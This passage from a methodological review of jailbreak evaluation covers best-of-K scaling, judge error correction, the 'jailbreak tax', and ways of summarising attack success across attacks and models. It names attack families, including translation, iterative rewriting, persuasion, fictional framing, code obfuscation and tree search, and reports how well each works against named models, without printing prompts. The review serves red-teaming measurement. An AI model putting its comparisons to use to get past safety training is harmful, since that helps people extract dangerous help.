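If *a* and *b* are both 1, every value of *p* is equally likely and the average failure rate is exactly 1 / (*K* + 1). Making ten times as many attempts then cuts the failure rate to about a tenth. The second row of the table uses *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 24.5, which makes requests with a tiny *p* more common. With these values, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 only reduces the failure rate from 44% to 15%.

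Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law if and only if the density of *p* behaves like a power of *p* near zero, so an exact Beta distribution is not required. This also explained why the success rate for Llama 3 8B had risen faster than any power law in the earlier data. Every request had succeeded against that model within the permitted attempts, so there was no group of very resistant requests to slow the average's rise.

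### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Testers can use this theory to estimate a best-of-1,000 rate without making 1,000 attempts per request. A request with a *p* of 1% has a 37% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, but almost no chance of producing none in 1,000. Putting each request's observed share of successes into the formula and averaging the results would wrongly treat a request that failed 100 times as one that can never succeed.

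Feng and colleagues instead fit a Beta distribution to the successes and failures on all the requests together, so a request with no successes can still have a small *p*. They tested this on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two target models and two judges, predicting the best-of-1,000 rate from 100 attempts per request. Their predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 for the shortcut. In one case the true rate was 93%, and the shortcut predicted 77% while their method predicted 89%. Errors were larger when some requests had many more attempts than others. The fitted curve applies only to one combination of requests, attack, model and judge, so a tester who changes any of these has to fit it again.

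*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that the average follows a true power law. Biroli ran up to 10,000 attempts on each of 400 AdvBench requests and found that the exponent kept growing with the number of attempts. A log-normal distribution of *p*, which has fewer extremely resistant requests than a Beta distribution, fitted better. His predictions of the share of requests still unbroken, made from the first 100 attempts, were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 on one model and nearly 2 on another for Feng and colleagues' method.

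On the first of those models, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, when fewer than one request in a thousand would remain unbroken. A 1.7-fold error in so small a fraction barely affects the success rate. It matters more when estimating how many attempts the most resistant requests will withstand.

Biroli also explains why some researchers have seen the failure rate switch back to exponential decay after many attempts. A test set contains a finite number of requests, and eventually all but the hardest are likely to have succeeded at least once. From then on, the failure rate depends only on that hardest request. The switch comes later with a larger test set. The far end of a best-of-K curve can therefore depend heavily on whether the tester included one unusually difficult request.

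### Equal budgets and success curves

The simplest way to fix mismatched comparisons is to give every attack the same number of attempts. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) re-tested 11 attacks this way. They counted attempts in target calls, which are responses from the model under attack, including refusals. They allowed an attack up to 100 calls for each of 200 HarmBench requests, stopped at the first success, and recorded the success rate at every budget up to 100 calls.

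The ranking of attacks depended on how many calls each was allowed. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attack that uses a second model to search through a branching set of prompts succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for random changes to the text. After 100 calls, the random changes had succeeded on 96.0% and the search on 91.5%. Averaged over five target models, random changes succeeded on 81.3% of requests, a higher rate than six of the seven attacks that use a second model to write prompts. Much of the apparent advantage of sophisticated attacks in earlier papers may therefore have come from extra attempts.

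Random changes did far worse in a separate test with 20 calls, 100 requests and a different judge. They succeeded on 36% of requests to an open-weight OpenAI model, but only 12% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% on GPT-5 and 2% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These commercial models may be harder to jailbreak through repeated attempts, but 20 calls are too few to show what would happen after hundreds.

No single budget is right for every purpose, so both He and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of success against attempts. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which changing the budget reverses the ranking of two attacks. On the Vicuna model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 responses, while an attack based on a fictional scenario succeeded on 32% with one response. When both were allowed at most five responses,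 the rewriting attack dropped to 16% and the fictional scenario rose to 66%. The rewriting attack was also cut from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses was not the only cause of its drop.

For attacks that do not adapt, testers can draw the curve from one stored set of responses. If *s* of *M* stored responses to a request succeeded, the chance that a random selection of *K* of them includes a success is

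1 − C(*M* − *s*, *K*) / C(*M*, *K*),

where C(*M*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* items from *M*. With five successes in 100 responses, this gives 5% for one attempt and 42% for ten. The method cannot go beyond *M* attempts, which is why longer forecasts need a fitted distribution.

A curve also shows when further attempts stop being worthwhile. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), one iterative attack achieved 247 of its 477 successes against Fable 5 at the first step, and new successes were much rarer by the third. If *p* varies widely between requests, this pattern would appear even if later prompts were just as good, because the attack succeeds on the easiest requests first and the remaining ones are harder.

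### Equal calls at unequal cost

Attacks given equal numbers of target calls can still require different amounts of computation and human work. In the 20-call test, the branching search also averaged about 50 calls per request to its own prompt-writing model, while the random changes required none. He and colleagues report these calls separately, but they do not count the length of the responses, the price of the service or the work of writing templates by hand. This makes hand-written attacks appear to need less work than they do. One set of eight templates broke 90.7% of requests on average within eight calls, but that count excludes the work of designing the templates. The protocol also leaves out attacks that take several turns of conversation.

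Target calls are still a sensible common measure, because every attack on a deployed model has to make them and outsiders can count them. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, point out that each call also gives the provider another chance to notice the attack and intervene. They propose a score that deducts up to a fifth of a point from each success, depending on how many extra calls it took.

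The size of that deduction is arbitrary, and the adjusted rate also depends on how the attack records its calls. For one iterative attack in their test, the adjusted rate was four-fifths of the ordinary rate on all three models, because the test counted every success as taking the full 20 rounds. The adjustment therefore did not show how quickly the attack worked. A success curve would have shown this without anyone having to agree on a deduction. The number of calls to the target model also does not establish how much money the attacker spent.

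### Counting only successes that recur

Best-of-K rates count a jailbreak as successful even if it works only once by chance. Monteuuis and colleagues propose instead counting a jailbreak only if all *k* evaluations of it come out as harmful. They tested four attacks on five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two classifiers as judges. Raising *k* from 1 to 10 lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations they tried. One attack's success rate fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks did not change.

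The drop under the paper's stricter rule disappeared when the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero. If the model's answers had been changing between evaluations, a consistent judge would still have rejected some of them. The drop therefore came from the judge scoring the same material inconsistently, not from jailbreaks that work only some of the time, which the rule is meant to expose. Setting the judge's temperature to zero removes this noise and takes fewer calls than asking it ten times, though a consistent judge can still be wrong.

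Monteuuis and colleagues also applied the rule during the search for jailbreaks, accepting a prompt only after ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. This raised the share of prompts that later passed the ten-verdict test by 12 to 30 percentage points. A search that accepts the first apparent success among as many as 10,000 candidates will often pick one that succeeded by chance.

If the rule did apply to fresh responses from the model, the expected rate would be the average of *p*^*k*, because all *k* attempts would have to succeed. For ten out of ten, the rate would be practically zero in the top row of the invented table, where every request has a *p* of 2%, but still 2% in the bottom row. The rule therefore counts only requests that the model answers reliably, rather than all those it answers at least occasionally, as a best-of-K rate does.

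The more useful rate depends on the attacker. Someone who wants one set of instructions for a weapon needs only one success, if they can recognise a correct answer. Someone who sells a jailbreak to others, or builds it into an automated fraud, needs it to work most of the time. The best-of-K rate describes the first threat and the repeated-success rate describes the second, so requiring repeated success does not correct an inflated best-of-K rate.

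### What early stopping does to the data

Many testers stop trying a request once one attempt succeeds. This saves money and, if the judge is accurate, doesn't change the best-of-K rate, but it distorts other figures calculated from the same results.

Suppose half the requests have a *p* of 50% and the other half have a *p* of 2%. The one-shot rate is 26%. If the tester makes ten attempts per request, the pooled rate should also be about 26%. If the tester instead stops at the first success, with a limit of ten attempts, an easy request takes two attempts on average and a hard one takes about nine. Most of the attempts then come from hard requests, so the pooled rate falls to about 11%, although the model has not changed.

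Average call counts need similar care, because they depend partly on how many requests never break. He and colleagues count each of those requests as having used the full 100 calls. For random text changes, this gives an average of 60.9 calls on OpenAI's larger open-weight model and 64.2 on GPT-4o. GPT-4o's average is higher because more requests never broke on it. Among the requests that did break, the averages work out at about 45 calls for the open-weight model and 34 for GPT-4o.

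Stopping at the first declared success also means that the judge's errors affect which responses are collected. If the judge wrongly declares a success on the third attempt, the tester never runs the fourth, and a better judge cannot recover the missing responses later. The tester can avoid this by completing all *K* attempts, at least on a random sample of requests, and keeping every response with its verdict. Such records are rare. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough to recalculate the rates.

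## Judging which responses count as successes

A tester who has kept every response can rescore them with a different judge. This may change the success rate more than switching attacks would, because judges differ in what they count as a success and in how often they make mistakes.

### What judges look for

Standards for a successful jailbreak range from counting any response that is not a refusal to counting only help that would work. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) defines a strict standard, under which a response must be relevant to the harmful aim, factually correct, complete enough to use and, if it gives steps, in an order that works. The paper proposes using this standard alongside looser ones, because a model that answers a request for help building a weapon with incorrect chemistry has still failed to refuse.

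Phrase matching is the loosest standard. A program searches the response for phrases such as "I cannot help with that" and counts the response as a success if it finds none. This takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same response, but it also counts gibberish and off-topic answers as successes. Moderation classifiers, which detect offensive text, may flag an insult that is useless to the attacker and miss dangerous instructions written in neutral language.

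HarmBench's judge is a version of Llama 2 13B trained to recognise whether a response carries out a described harmful behaviour. Many testers instead give written instructions to a general-purpose model. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares several such designs. With JailbreakBench's instructions, the model gives one overall verdict, while with StrongREJECT's it gives separate ratings. JADES, a newer judge, breaks the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the parts of the response that address each one. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) proposes comparing the response with a reference answer, so that harmful text that strays from the request does not count.

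Some testers use a panel of several models as judges, and one study of three Claude models used five. Testers usually check automated judges against human labels, but human labeling is expensive and people don't always agree. Souly and colleagues spent their whole $2,500 budget to have five people label 1,361 responses.

### The StrongREJECT score

StrongREJECT's judge marks whether the response is a refusal (1 for yes, 0 for no) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

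score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A response that is not a refusal gets (*s* + *c* − 2) / 8, where *s* and *c* are the original ratings for specificity and convincingness. An answer with ratings of 4 and 3 therefore scores 0.625. A vague, unconvincing response with two ratings of 1 gets zero, the same as a refusal, although phrase matching would count it as a full success. A very specific but wholly unconvincing answer, with ratings of 5 and 1, scores exactly 0.5, so it doesn't count as a success in a study that requires a score above 0.5.

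Souly and colleagues compared this score with the median rating of their five labellers, on responses to 17 jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching averaged 0.48 higher than the labellers' ratings, and OpenAI's moderation service averaged 0.16 lower. StrongREJECT and HarmBench's judge were both within about 0.02. On GPT-3.5, phrase matching's ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to rank jailbreaks higher when people found them less effective. The correlation for StrongREJECT was 0.85.

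Under the rubric, the judge rates whether an answer is convincing, not whether it is correct, and is supposed to choose the higher rating when in doubt. This limit matters for the most dangerous requests, because a detailed, confident recipe can get full marks even if it is useless.

### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can matter within a single study. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using 50 AdvBench requests. They scored the results with phrase matching, with a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of answers (from Huang and colleagues' work on generation settings), and with a larger Qwen3 model following StrongREJECT's instructions, with a threshold of 0.5. The table combines the three target models, so each figure is a share of 150 cases.

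| Type of attack | Phrase matching | Trained classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Refinement by a second model | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewriting by the target itself | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Gradient search for added text | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Genetic search over prompts | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
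| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Examples of harmful answers in the prompt | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| Mean of the eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranks first under phrase matching and last under the rubric judge. Vicuna's final responses explain much of the difference, because 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

The trained classifier accepted far more of the translated responses than the rubric judge did, but none of the fictional ones, so neither is consistently stricter. Phrase matching can also miss successes, because a model can apologise and then answer anyway. On Vicuna, persuasion succeeded on all 50 requests according to the rubric judge but on only 46 according to phrase matching. For each of the other four requests, every response contained a phrase from the refusal list, but the rubric judge rated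 at least one response helpful.

The table compares whole scoring procedures, not just judges. When an attack produced several responses, phrase matching counted the attack as a success if any response passed, and the rubric judge used the highest score. But the trained classifier evaluated only one response, which a separate model had selected.

The figures for the earlier reversal between the rewriting attack and the fictional scenario also came from the rubric judge. In the test that repeated unmodified requests 100 times, the 50% rate came from the rubric judge and the 100% rate from phrase matching. Some responses in that test were incoherent text containing words from the request.

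All three target models are small, and two date from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. The study also has no independent human labels, so it cannot establish each judge's error rate. Nguyen and colleagues ran the full experiment only once. The rubric judge's underlying model also helped create two of the attacks, persuasion and refinement by a second model. Persuasion ranked first under that judge but refinement ranked sixth, so there is no clear sign of bias towards those attacks.

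### How errors change the success rate

If testers know how often a judge makes mistakes, they can work out how those mistakes affect the measured success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it wrongly counts as successes. As before, α is the true success rate.

Suppose that α is 2%, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 5%. Out of 1,000 responses, 20 are real successes, and the judge recognises 18 of them. The other 980 are failures, and it wrongly counts 49 of those. It therefore reports 67 successes, or 6.7%. In general,

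observed rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

With a true success rate of 2%, the observed rate is 6.7%, and almost three-quarters of the responses counted as successes are really failures. This happens even though the judge is right about 95% of the time, because failures are so much more common than successes. If the true rate fell by half, from 4% to 2%, the observed rate would fall only from 8.4% to 6.7%, hiding most of the improvement. For a very weak model with a true rate of 80%, the observed rate would be too low, at 73%.

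Rearranging the formula gives a correction:

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Here, (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, which recovers the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model judges. It uses human-labelled responses to estimate both error rates, and its confidence interval includes the uncertainty in those estimates.

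That uncertainty can be large. If a tester checks 200 real failures and finds that the judge got 10 wrong, the estimated FPR is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.7% to 9.0%. With an observed rate of 6.7%, the low end gives a corrected rate of 4.6% and the high end gives a negative number. Estimating the FPR to within one percentage point would take about 1,800 labelled failures. For a well-protected model, it may take less work to have people read every declared success, though this would not find the successes the judge missed.

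A weak judge makes the correction unstable. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that the formula divides by TPR − FPR, so any error in the numerator is magnified as that difference shrinks. With a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40%, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected one. Fiedler finds that another method, PPI++, works better with weak judges. It starts from the success rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it according to how the judge's verdicts differ between that sample and the full test. It requires labelled responses from each model being compared.

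A judge's measured TPR and FPR also depend on which responses are chosen for labeling. *FinSafetyBench* (2026), a test of financial crime requests, reports a TPR of about 91.5% and an FPR of about 4.2% for its judge, measured against the majority view of three annotators. Those rates are close to the ones in the invented example, but the annotators saw roughly equal numbers of responses that the judge had declared successes and failures. The reported figures imply that about 96% of the declared successes were real and that about 9% of the declared failures were actually successes.

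Suppose the same proportions held in a test where the judge declared success on only 10% of responses. Out of 1,000 responses, it would find 96 real successes and miss about 80 among the 900 declared failures. The TPR would be about 55%, not 91.5%, and the true success rate would be nearly 18%. Correcting with the published error rates would instead give less than 7%. Testers can avoid this error by labelling a plain random sample, or by weighting each group by its share of all responses.

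### False successes over many attempts

Even a rare error can dominate a best-of-K rate. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failures and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

A model that never gave harmful help would then appear to fail on 63% of requests.

A judge's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. It may repeatedly misclassify answers to a few requests and make no mistakes on the rest, in which case extra attempts add fewer false successes than they would if mistakes were independent. But extra attempts can raise the number of requests with a false success and never lower it, so part of the rise in success rate may come from the judge's mistakes. Checking the judge on single responses is therefore not enough to justify a best-of-K rate.

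*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found evidence of this in attacks on open-weight models. In one comparison, random changes to the text had the highest success rate of any attack tested, but the lowest once each attack's rate was multiplied by the share of its declared successes that people confirmed. This adjustment is rough because it ignores successes the judge missed and treats each request as if it had only one declared success. The paper recommends collecting several declared successes for each request, which makes it more likely that at least one is real.

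### When one judge treats models differently

Even using the same judge for every model can make success rates look different when they are equal. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on both but makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%.

Those figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the system that scores 0.60, and 76% and 16% on the other. The judge more readily counts answers from the first system as successes, perhaps because of their style, so a reader would wrongly conclude that this system was easier to jailbreak.

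Correcting both scores with one set of error rates makes the comparison less accurate. If the tester measured the judge's error rates only on the second system and applied them to both, the second system's score would be correct at 50%, but the first's would be about 73%. The gap would grow from 14 points to 23. Fiedler found a case where shared error rates led to a confident but reversed ranking of two models on biology exam questions. Testers need a separate labelled sample for each model, at least until they have shown that the judge's errors are similar across models.

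Such differences do occur in jailbreak tests. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. This rarely happened with other models. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that span several turns of conversation, reports that its GPT-based judge had especially low agreement with people on answers from DeepSeek and Qwen3. Its other judge, Llama Guard, marked many harmless answers as unsafe.

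Judges' errors can also differ between attacks. Attacks that add meaningless text to a prompt may cause more garbled responses, which some judges count as successes. Huang and colleagues' judge accepted responses made up entirely of technical markers until the team filtered them out.

### How well judges agree with people

Mu tested six judges on the same two sets of human-labelled responses. One set has 400 responses, including refusals. The other has 330 and leaves out refusals, which are the easiest cases to judge. Mu used the same underlying model for the five judges that follow written instructions, so the test mainly compares instructions and scoring methods.

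JADES did best on both sets, with accuracies of 92.3% and 95.2% and false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT was second, with accuracies of 89.5% and 93.0%. Judges that split the decision into parts therefore did better than those that gave a single verdict. JADES's developers created the first set of responses, which may have suited their definition of success, but JADES also led on the second set, which came from a rival judge's developers.

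When most responses are failures, accuracy can make a judge look better than it is. In the second set, 257 of the 330 responses were failures, so a judge that labeled every response a failure would be 78% accurate. JailbreakBench's judge was 85.5% accurate, but more than a third of the responses it labeled successes were failures.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four judges with human labels for 6,642 responses from four open-weight models and found that, on average, the judges did little better than chance. In this study, the accuracy of HarmBench's judge fell as low as 45%, on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to unmodified requests, compared with 88% on Mu's first set. The human labelers judged whether the model complied with the request, so they did not reject answers merely because the instructions would not work.

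The gap probably arises mainly from how the researchers chose the responses. They labelled only those that a small StrongREJECT judge had already classified as successful, some of them from attacks with up to 10,000 attempts per request. People rated 78% of these responses harmless, so the set consists largely of one judge's mistakes, and other judges are likely to make many of the same ones. The result does not show that judges are near chance on ordinary responses. It is still a serious reason for caution about attacks that make many attempts, because a best-of-10,000 success rate depends on the responses that a judge has picked out.

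A panel of judges may not solve the problem, because on several kinds of request the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. Restricting the test to the 41 requests easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%, but this selection may leave out subtler harms.

Other judges undercount successes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from FAR.AI, describes a judge that scores each response on compliance, relevance and how many items on a list of harmful details it contains. A response counts as a success only if it passes all three thresholds. On 600 human-labelled responses, the judge wrongly accepted 2.3% of failures but missed 23.6% of successes. It missed 33% of successes in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity.

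Those misses can keep a jailbreak from counting as universal, which the report defines as succeeding on more than 75% of the requests in a domain. If the judge missed a third of biology successes at random, a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67% and fail to qualify. The misses cannot be completely random, since Timm and colleagues found ten universal biology jailbreaks against Grok 4.3. But their biology counts may still be too low, and comparisons between biology and cybersecurity partly reflect the judge's errors.

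The 89.0% overall agreement in that test may also be slightly too high. After the first comparison, the team re-examined every case where the judge and the human label disagreed, but none where they agreed. This can correct human errors that lowered the agreement rate, but not those that raised it. As in *FinSafetyBench*, much of the sample contained equal numbers of declared successes and failures, so the error rates across all responses may differ from those in the sample.

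Readers should check whether a published error rate is a share of all responses or only of the real failures or successes. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6% on 270 responses. Both are shares of all 270, or 10 and 26 responses. Combined with the paper's other figures, they imply that the judge wrongly accepted about 13% of the real failures and missed about 13% of the real successes. Using 3.7% in the correction formula would therefore remove far too few false successes.

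Human labels are also imperfect. Two experts in that study had a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the FAR.AI test, kappa was 0.80. Informed people would disagree about some of the cases that look like a judge's errors.

### Whether the answers would help anyone

Most of these labels show only whether a model complied, not whether its answer was correct. For example, the FAR.AI labellers were not subject specialists and required only that technical answers be specific enough for an expert to assess. Testing the accuracy of weapon instructions is difficult and dangerous, so researchers have looked for safer substitutes.

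Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to decline maths or biology questions, then used jailbreaks to get answers and marked them. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy.

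The jailbroken model's accuracy excludes refusals, so the tax measures the quality of its answers separately from the attack's success rate. The 70-billion-parameter model originally solved 94% of a set of school maths problems. Under an attack in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, it lost 91% of that accuracy, leaving about 8% of its answers correct. An attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance reduced accuracy only slightly.

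There was no clear link between an attack's success rate and its jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, so a ranking by success rate can favour the less useful attack. Suppose one attack gets answers to 90% of requests but only 8% of those answers are right, while another gets answers to 40% of requests and 90% of those are right. The first gets correct answers to about 7% of all requests and the second to 36%.

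Souly and colleagues had similarly found that, among 37 jailbreaks, those best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers. They saw this both when they gave the jailbreak prompts to a model with no safety training, where refusal was not an issue, and when they applied the jailbreaks to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o.

This loss of quality appears to be shrinking in newer models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, to five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its original accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed maximum reasoning. Many of the jailbreaks hid the question in a code, which the stronger models were better at reading.

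Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The newer study covers more capable models and uses fixed templates and codes, which leave the question intact. When a second model rewrites the prompt, it may lose or distort part of the question, and a more capable target can't recover the lost information. The jailbreak tax may therefore remain high for some attacks. But developers can't count on jailbreaks to make a strong model's answers useless, and Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on this when arguing that a model is safe.

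Performance may still drop more on harder tasks. Across all the Claude models, the loss was 21.8% on questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mainly tested recall. In a preliminary test of a longer task that the model had to carry out itself, performance fell by an average of 40% for a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. Multiple-choice questions also include the right answer among the options, which an attacker asking for instructions would not have.

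A correct answer may still add little to what an attacker could find elsewhere. Souly and colleagues chose requests that someone with internet access could answer well within an hour, partly so that publishing the responses would be safe. A perfect StrongREJECT score on those requests is evidence that the safeguards failed, but not that the attacker gained a new ability.

Other harmful responses, such as a threatening letter or a false accusation, can hurt their target without containing any correct information. A test set that mixes requests for this kind of text with requests for technical instructions needs a different success criterion for each.

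## Combining results across attacks and types of harm

Once the judges have scored every response, testers combine the verdicts into a summary. The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), in Turin, ran a test large enough to show how much the choice of summary matters. AI4I's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covered two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. A revised version added Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, and re-scored the earlier results with new judges.

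The test applies four families of attack to 7,826 requests, which cover ten types of harm and 55 subtypes. In tree search, a second model writes a branching set of prompts and drops the weaker branches. In iterative rewriting, the second model revises a prompt after each refusal. Persuasion reframes each request once, without feedback from the target. Static obfuscation applies six fixed disguises to each request. A scoring model flagged apparent successes during the attacks. In the revised version, five other models then judged the flagged responses, and a response counted as a success only if at least four of them agreed that it was one.

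AI4I counts each run of an attack on a request as one attempt, although the runs differ greatly in size. A run of static obfuscation is a single message, while a run of iterative rewriting includes up to 12 rounds in each of eight parallel streams, for a maximum of 96 responses.

### Three summaries of the same counts

The revised counts for the two original models are:

| Attack | Opus 4.8: successes / runs | Rate | Fable 5: successes / runs | Rate |
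|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 667 / 7,826 | 8.52% | 393 / 7,826 | 5.02% |
| Iterative rewriting | 333 / 4,346 | 7.66% | 177 / 3,766 | 4.70% |
| Persuasion | 235 / 7,826 | 3.00% | 33 / 7,826 | 0.42% |
| Static obfuscation | 80 / 46,956 | 0.17% | 17 / 46,956 | 0.04% |
| Total | 1,315 / 66,954 | | 620 / 66,374 | |

For Opus 4.8, the pooled rate is 1,315 / 66,954, or about 2.0%. The equal-weight mean of the four rates is

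(8.52 + 7.66 + 3.00 + 0.17) / 4 ≈ 4.8%.

The worst-case rate for Opus 4.8 is the 8.5% for tree search. The same calculations for Fable 5 give 0.9%, 2.5% and 5.0%. Fable 5 has lower rates on all three measures, but comparing its worst-case rate with Opus 4.8's pooled rate would make Fable 5 look worse.

The pooled rate is so low because AI4I ran the weakest attack most often. If *n*ₐ is the number of runs of attack *a*, *r*ₐ is its success rate and *N* is the total number of runs, then

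pooled rate = Σ (*n*ₐ / *N*) · *r*ₐ.

Each attack's weight is therefore its share of the runs. Static obfuscation makes up 70% of the runs against Opus 4.8 but only 6% of the successes. If AI4I had used one disguise instead of six, with the same average success rate, the pooled rate would have been about 4.5%. With 60 disguises, it would have been about 0.4%. A tester can make any model look safer by this measure by adding attacks that don't work.

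A pooled rate is still the right summary when the test has the same mix of attacks as the setting of interest. If a company found from its logs that 70% of the attacks on its service were fixed disguises, it could weight the results for each type of attack by its share of the logs to estimate how often an attack succeeds. AI4I's proportions come from its own test schedule.

The equal-weight mean depends on how the tester groups the attacks, though not on the number of runs. Counting the six disguises as six separate attacks would give nine rates instead of four, and Opus 4.8's mean would drop from 4.8% to 2.2%. The mean is the chance of success for someone who picks an attack from the list at random, which few attackers would do. It is more useful for monitoring a fixed set of attacks, since it can reveal a change in the success rate of any of them.

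Of the three, the worst-case rate best represents an attacker who knows what works and uses it, because adding weak attacks cannot lower it. But finding the most successful attack requires testing all of them on the same requests. For Opus 4.8, iterative rewriting covered only 38 of the 55 subtypes and left out child safety, where tree search did best. The published figures imply that both attacks covered about the same 2,750 requests in four types of harm. Iterative rewriting succeeded on 250 of them and tree search on 233.

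That difference is small enough to be chance. The gap is clearer for Fable 5, where a software fault stopped iterative rewriting after 27 subtypes. The published figures imply that the rewriting attack fully covered four types of harm. It had 158 successes in those four, and tree search had 121. Fable 5's true worst-case rate may therefore be higher than 5.0%.

The revised version calls the 4.70% for iterative rewriting a lower bound, but only the count of 177 successes is certain to be one. More runs could have raised or lowered the rate. A higher rate is more likely, because tree search succeeded more often in the types of harm that iterative rewriting never reached.

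### An attacker who tries everything

None of these summaries gives the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded. AI4I listed this among the questions its study was meant to answer, but readers cannot calculate it from the published rates, which do not show how often different attacks succeeded on the same request.

The counts still limit union coverage for Opus 4.8 to between 9.2% and 16.8%. The upper limit assumes that no two successes involved the same request, which gives 1,315 / 7,826. The lower limit counts only the most successful attack within each type of harm and assumes that the others broke no additional requests, which gives 718 / 7,826. The same reasoning gives a range of 5.5% to 7.9% for Fable 5. AI4I could replace these ranges with exact figures by counting the distinct requests in its logs.

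Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that every paper on an attack with adjustable settings should report union coverage. They tested two attacks on small open-weight models, using 100 HarmBench requests and HarmBench's judge. One attack used iterative rewriting, with three prompt templates and up to three rounds, for nine configurations. The other hid the request in a code and had 36 configurations.

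| Attack | Target | Mean of all configurations | Best configuration | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative rewriting | Mistral 7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| Iterative rewriting | Qwen3 0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Code | Mistral 7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Code | Qwen3 0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Code | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

Union coverage, the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeded, exceeded the best configuration's success rate by 18 to 33 percentage points. Maple and colleagues conclude that different configurations succeed on different requests, so a developer who defends against only the best one will miss some of the danger. They add that the best configuration's success rate doesn't represent everything an attacker can do, because someone who fails with that configuration can switch to another.

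The gaps are real, but they do not establish that the configurations have different strengths. Three templates also give the attacker three tries. On Mistral 7B, the templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests with three rounds each. If the successes were independent and every request were equally hard, union coverage would be

1 − (0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31) ≈ 93%.

The actual figure was 88%, so the templates broke the same requests somewhat more often than they would by chance. One control would be to run the best template three times and count the requests it broke at least once. If the result were also close to 88%, extra attempts would explain the gap.

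Union coverage never falls as testers add configurations, and false successes inflate it. Readers therefore need a list of the configurations and the number of attempts to interpret it. With that information, it is the best of these summaries for representing the risk from an attacker who has time to try every configuration and can recognise a useful answer.

Maple and colleagues also propose a measure of how far the best configuration is from typical:

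variant sensitivity = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate.

For the code attack on Mistral 7B, the sensitivity is 0.80, and the best rate is five times the mean. Of the 36 configurations in that mean, 15 never worked. Six others share the setting that made the attack effective. Their rates range from 49% to 81%, and their sensitivity is only 0.19. A high sensitivity may therefore mean that an attack is unreliable, or just that the tester included settings that a competent attacker would abandon.

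### Comparing models that faced different attacks

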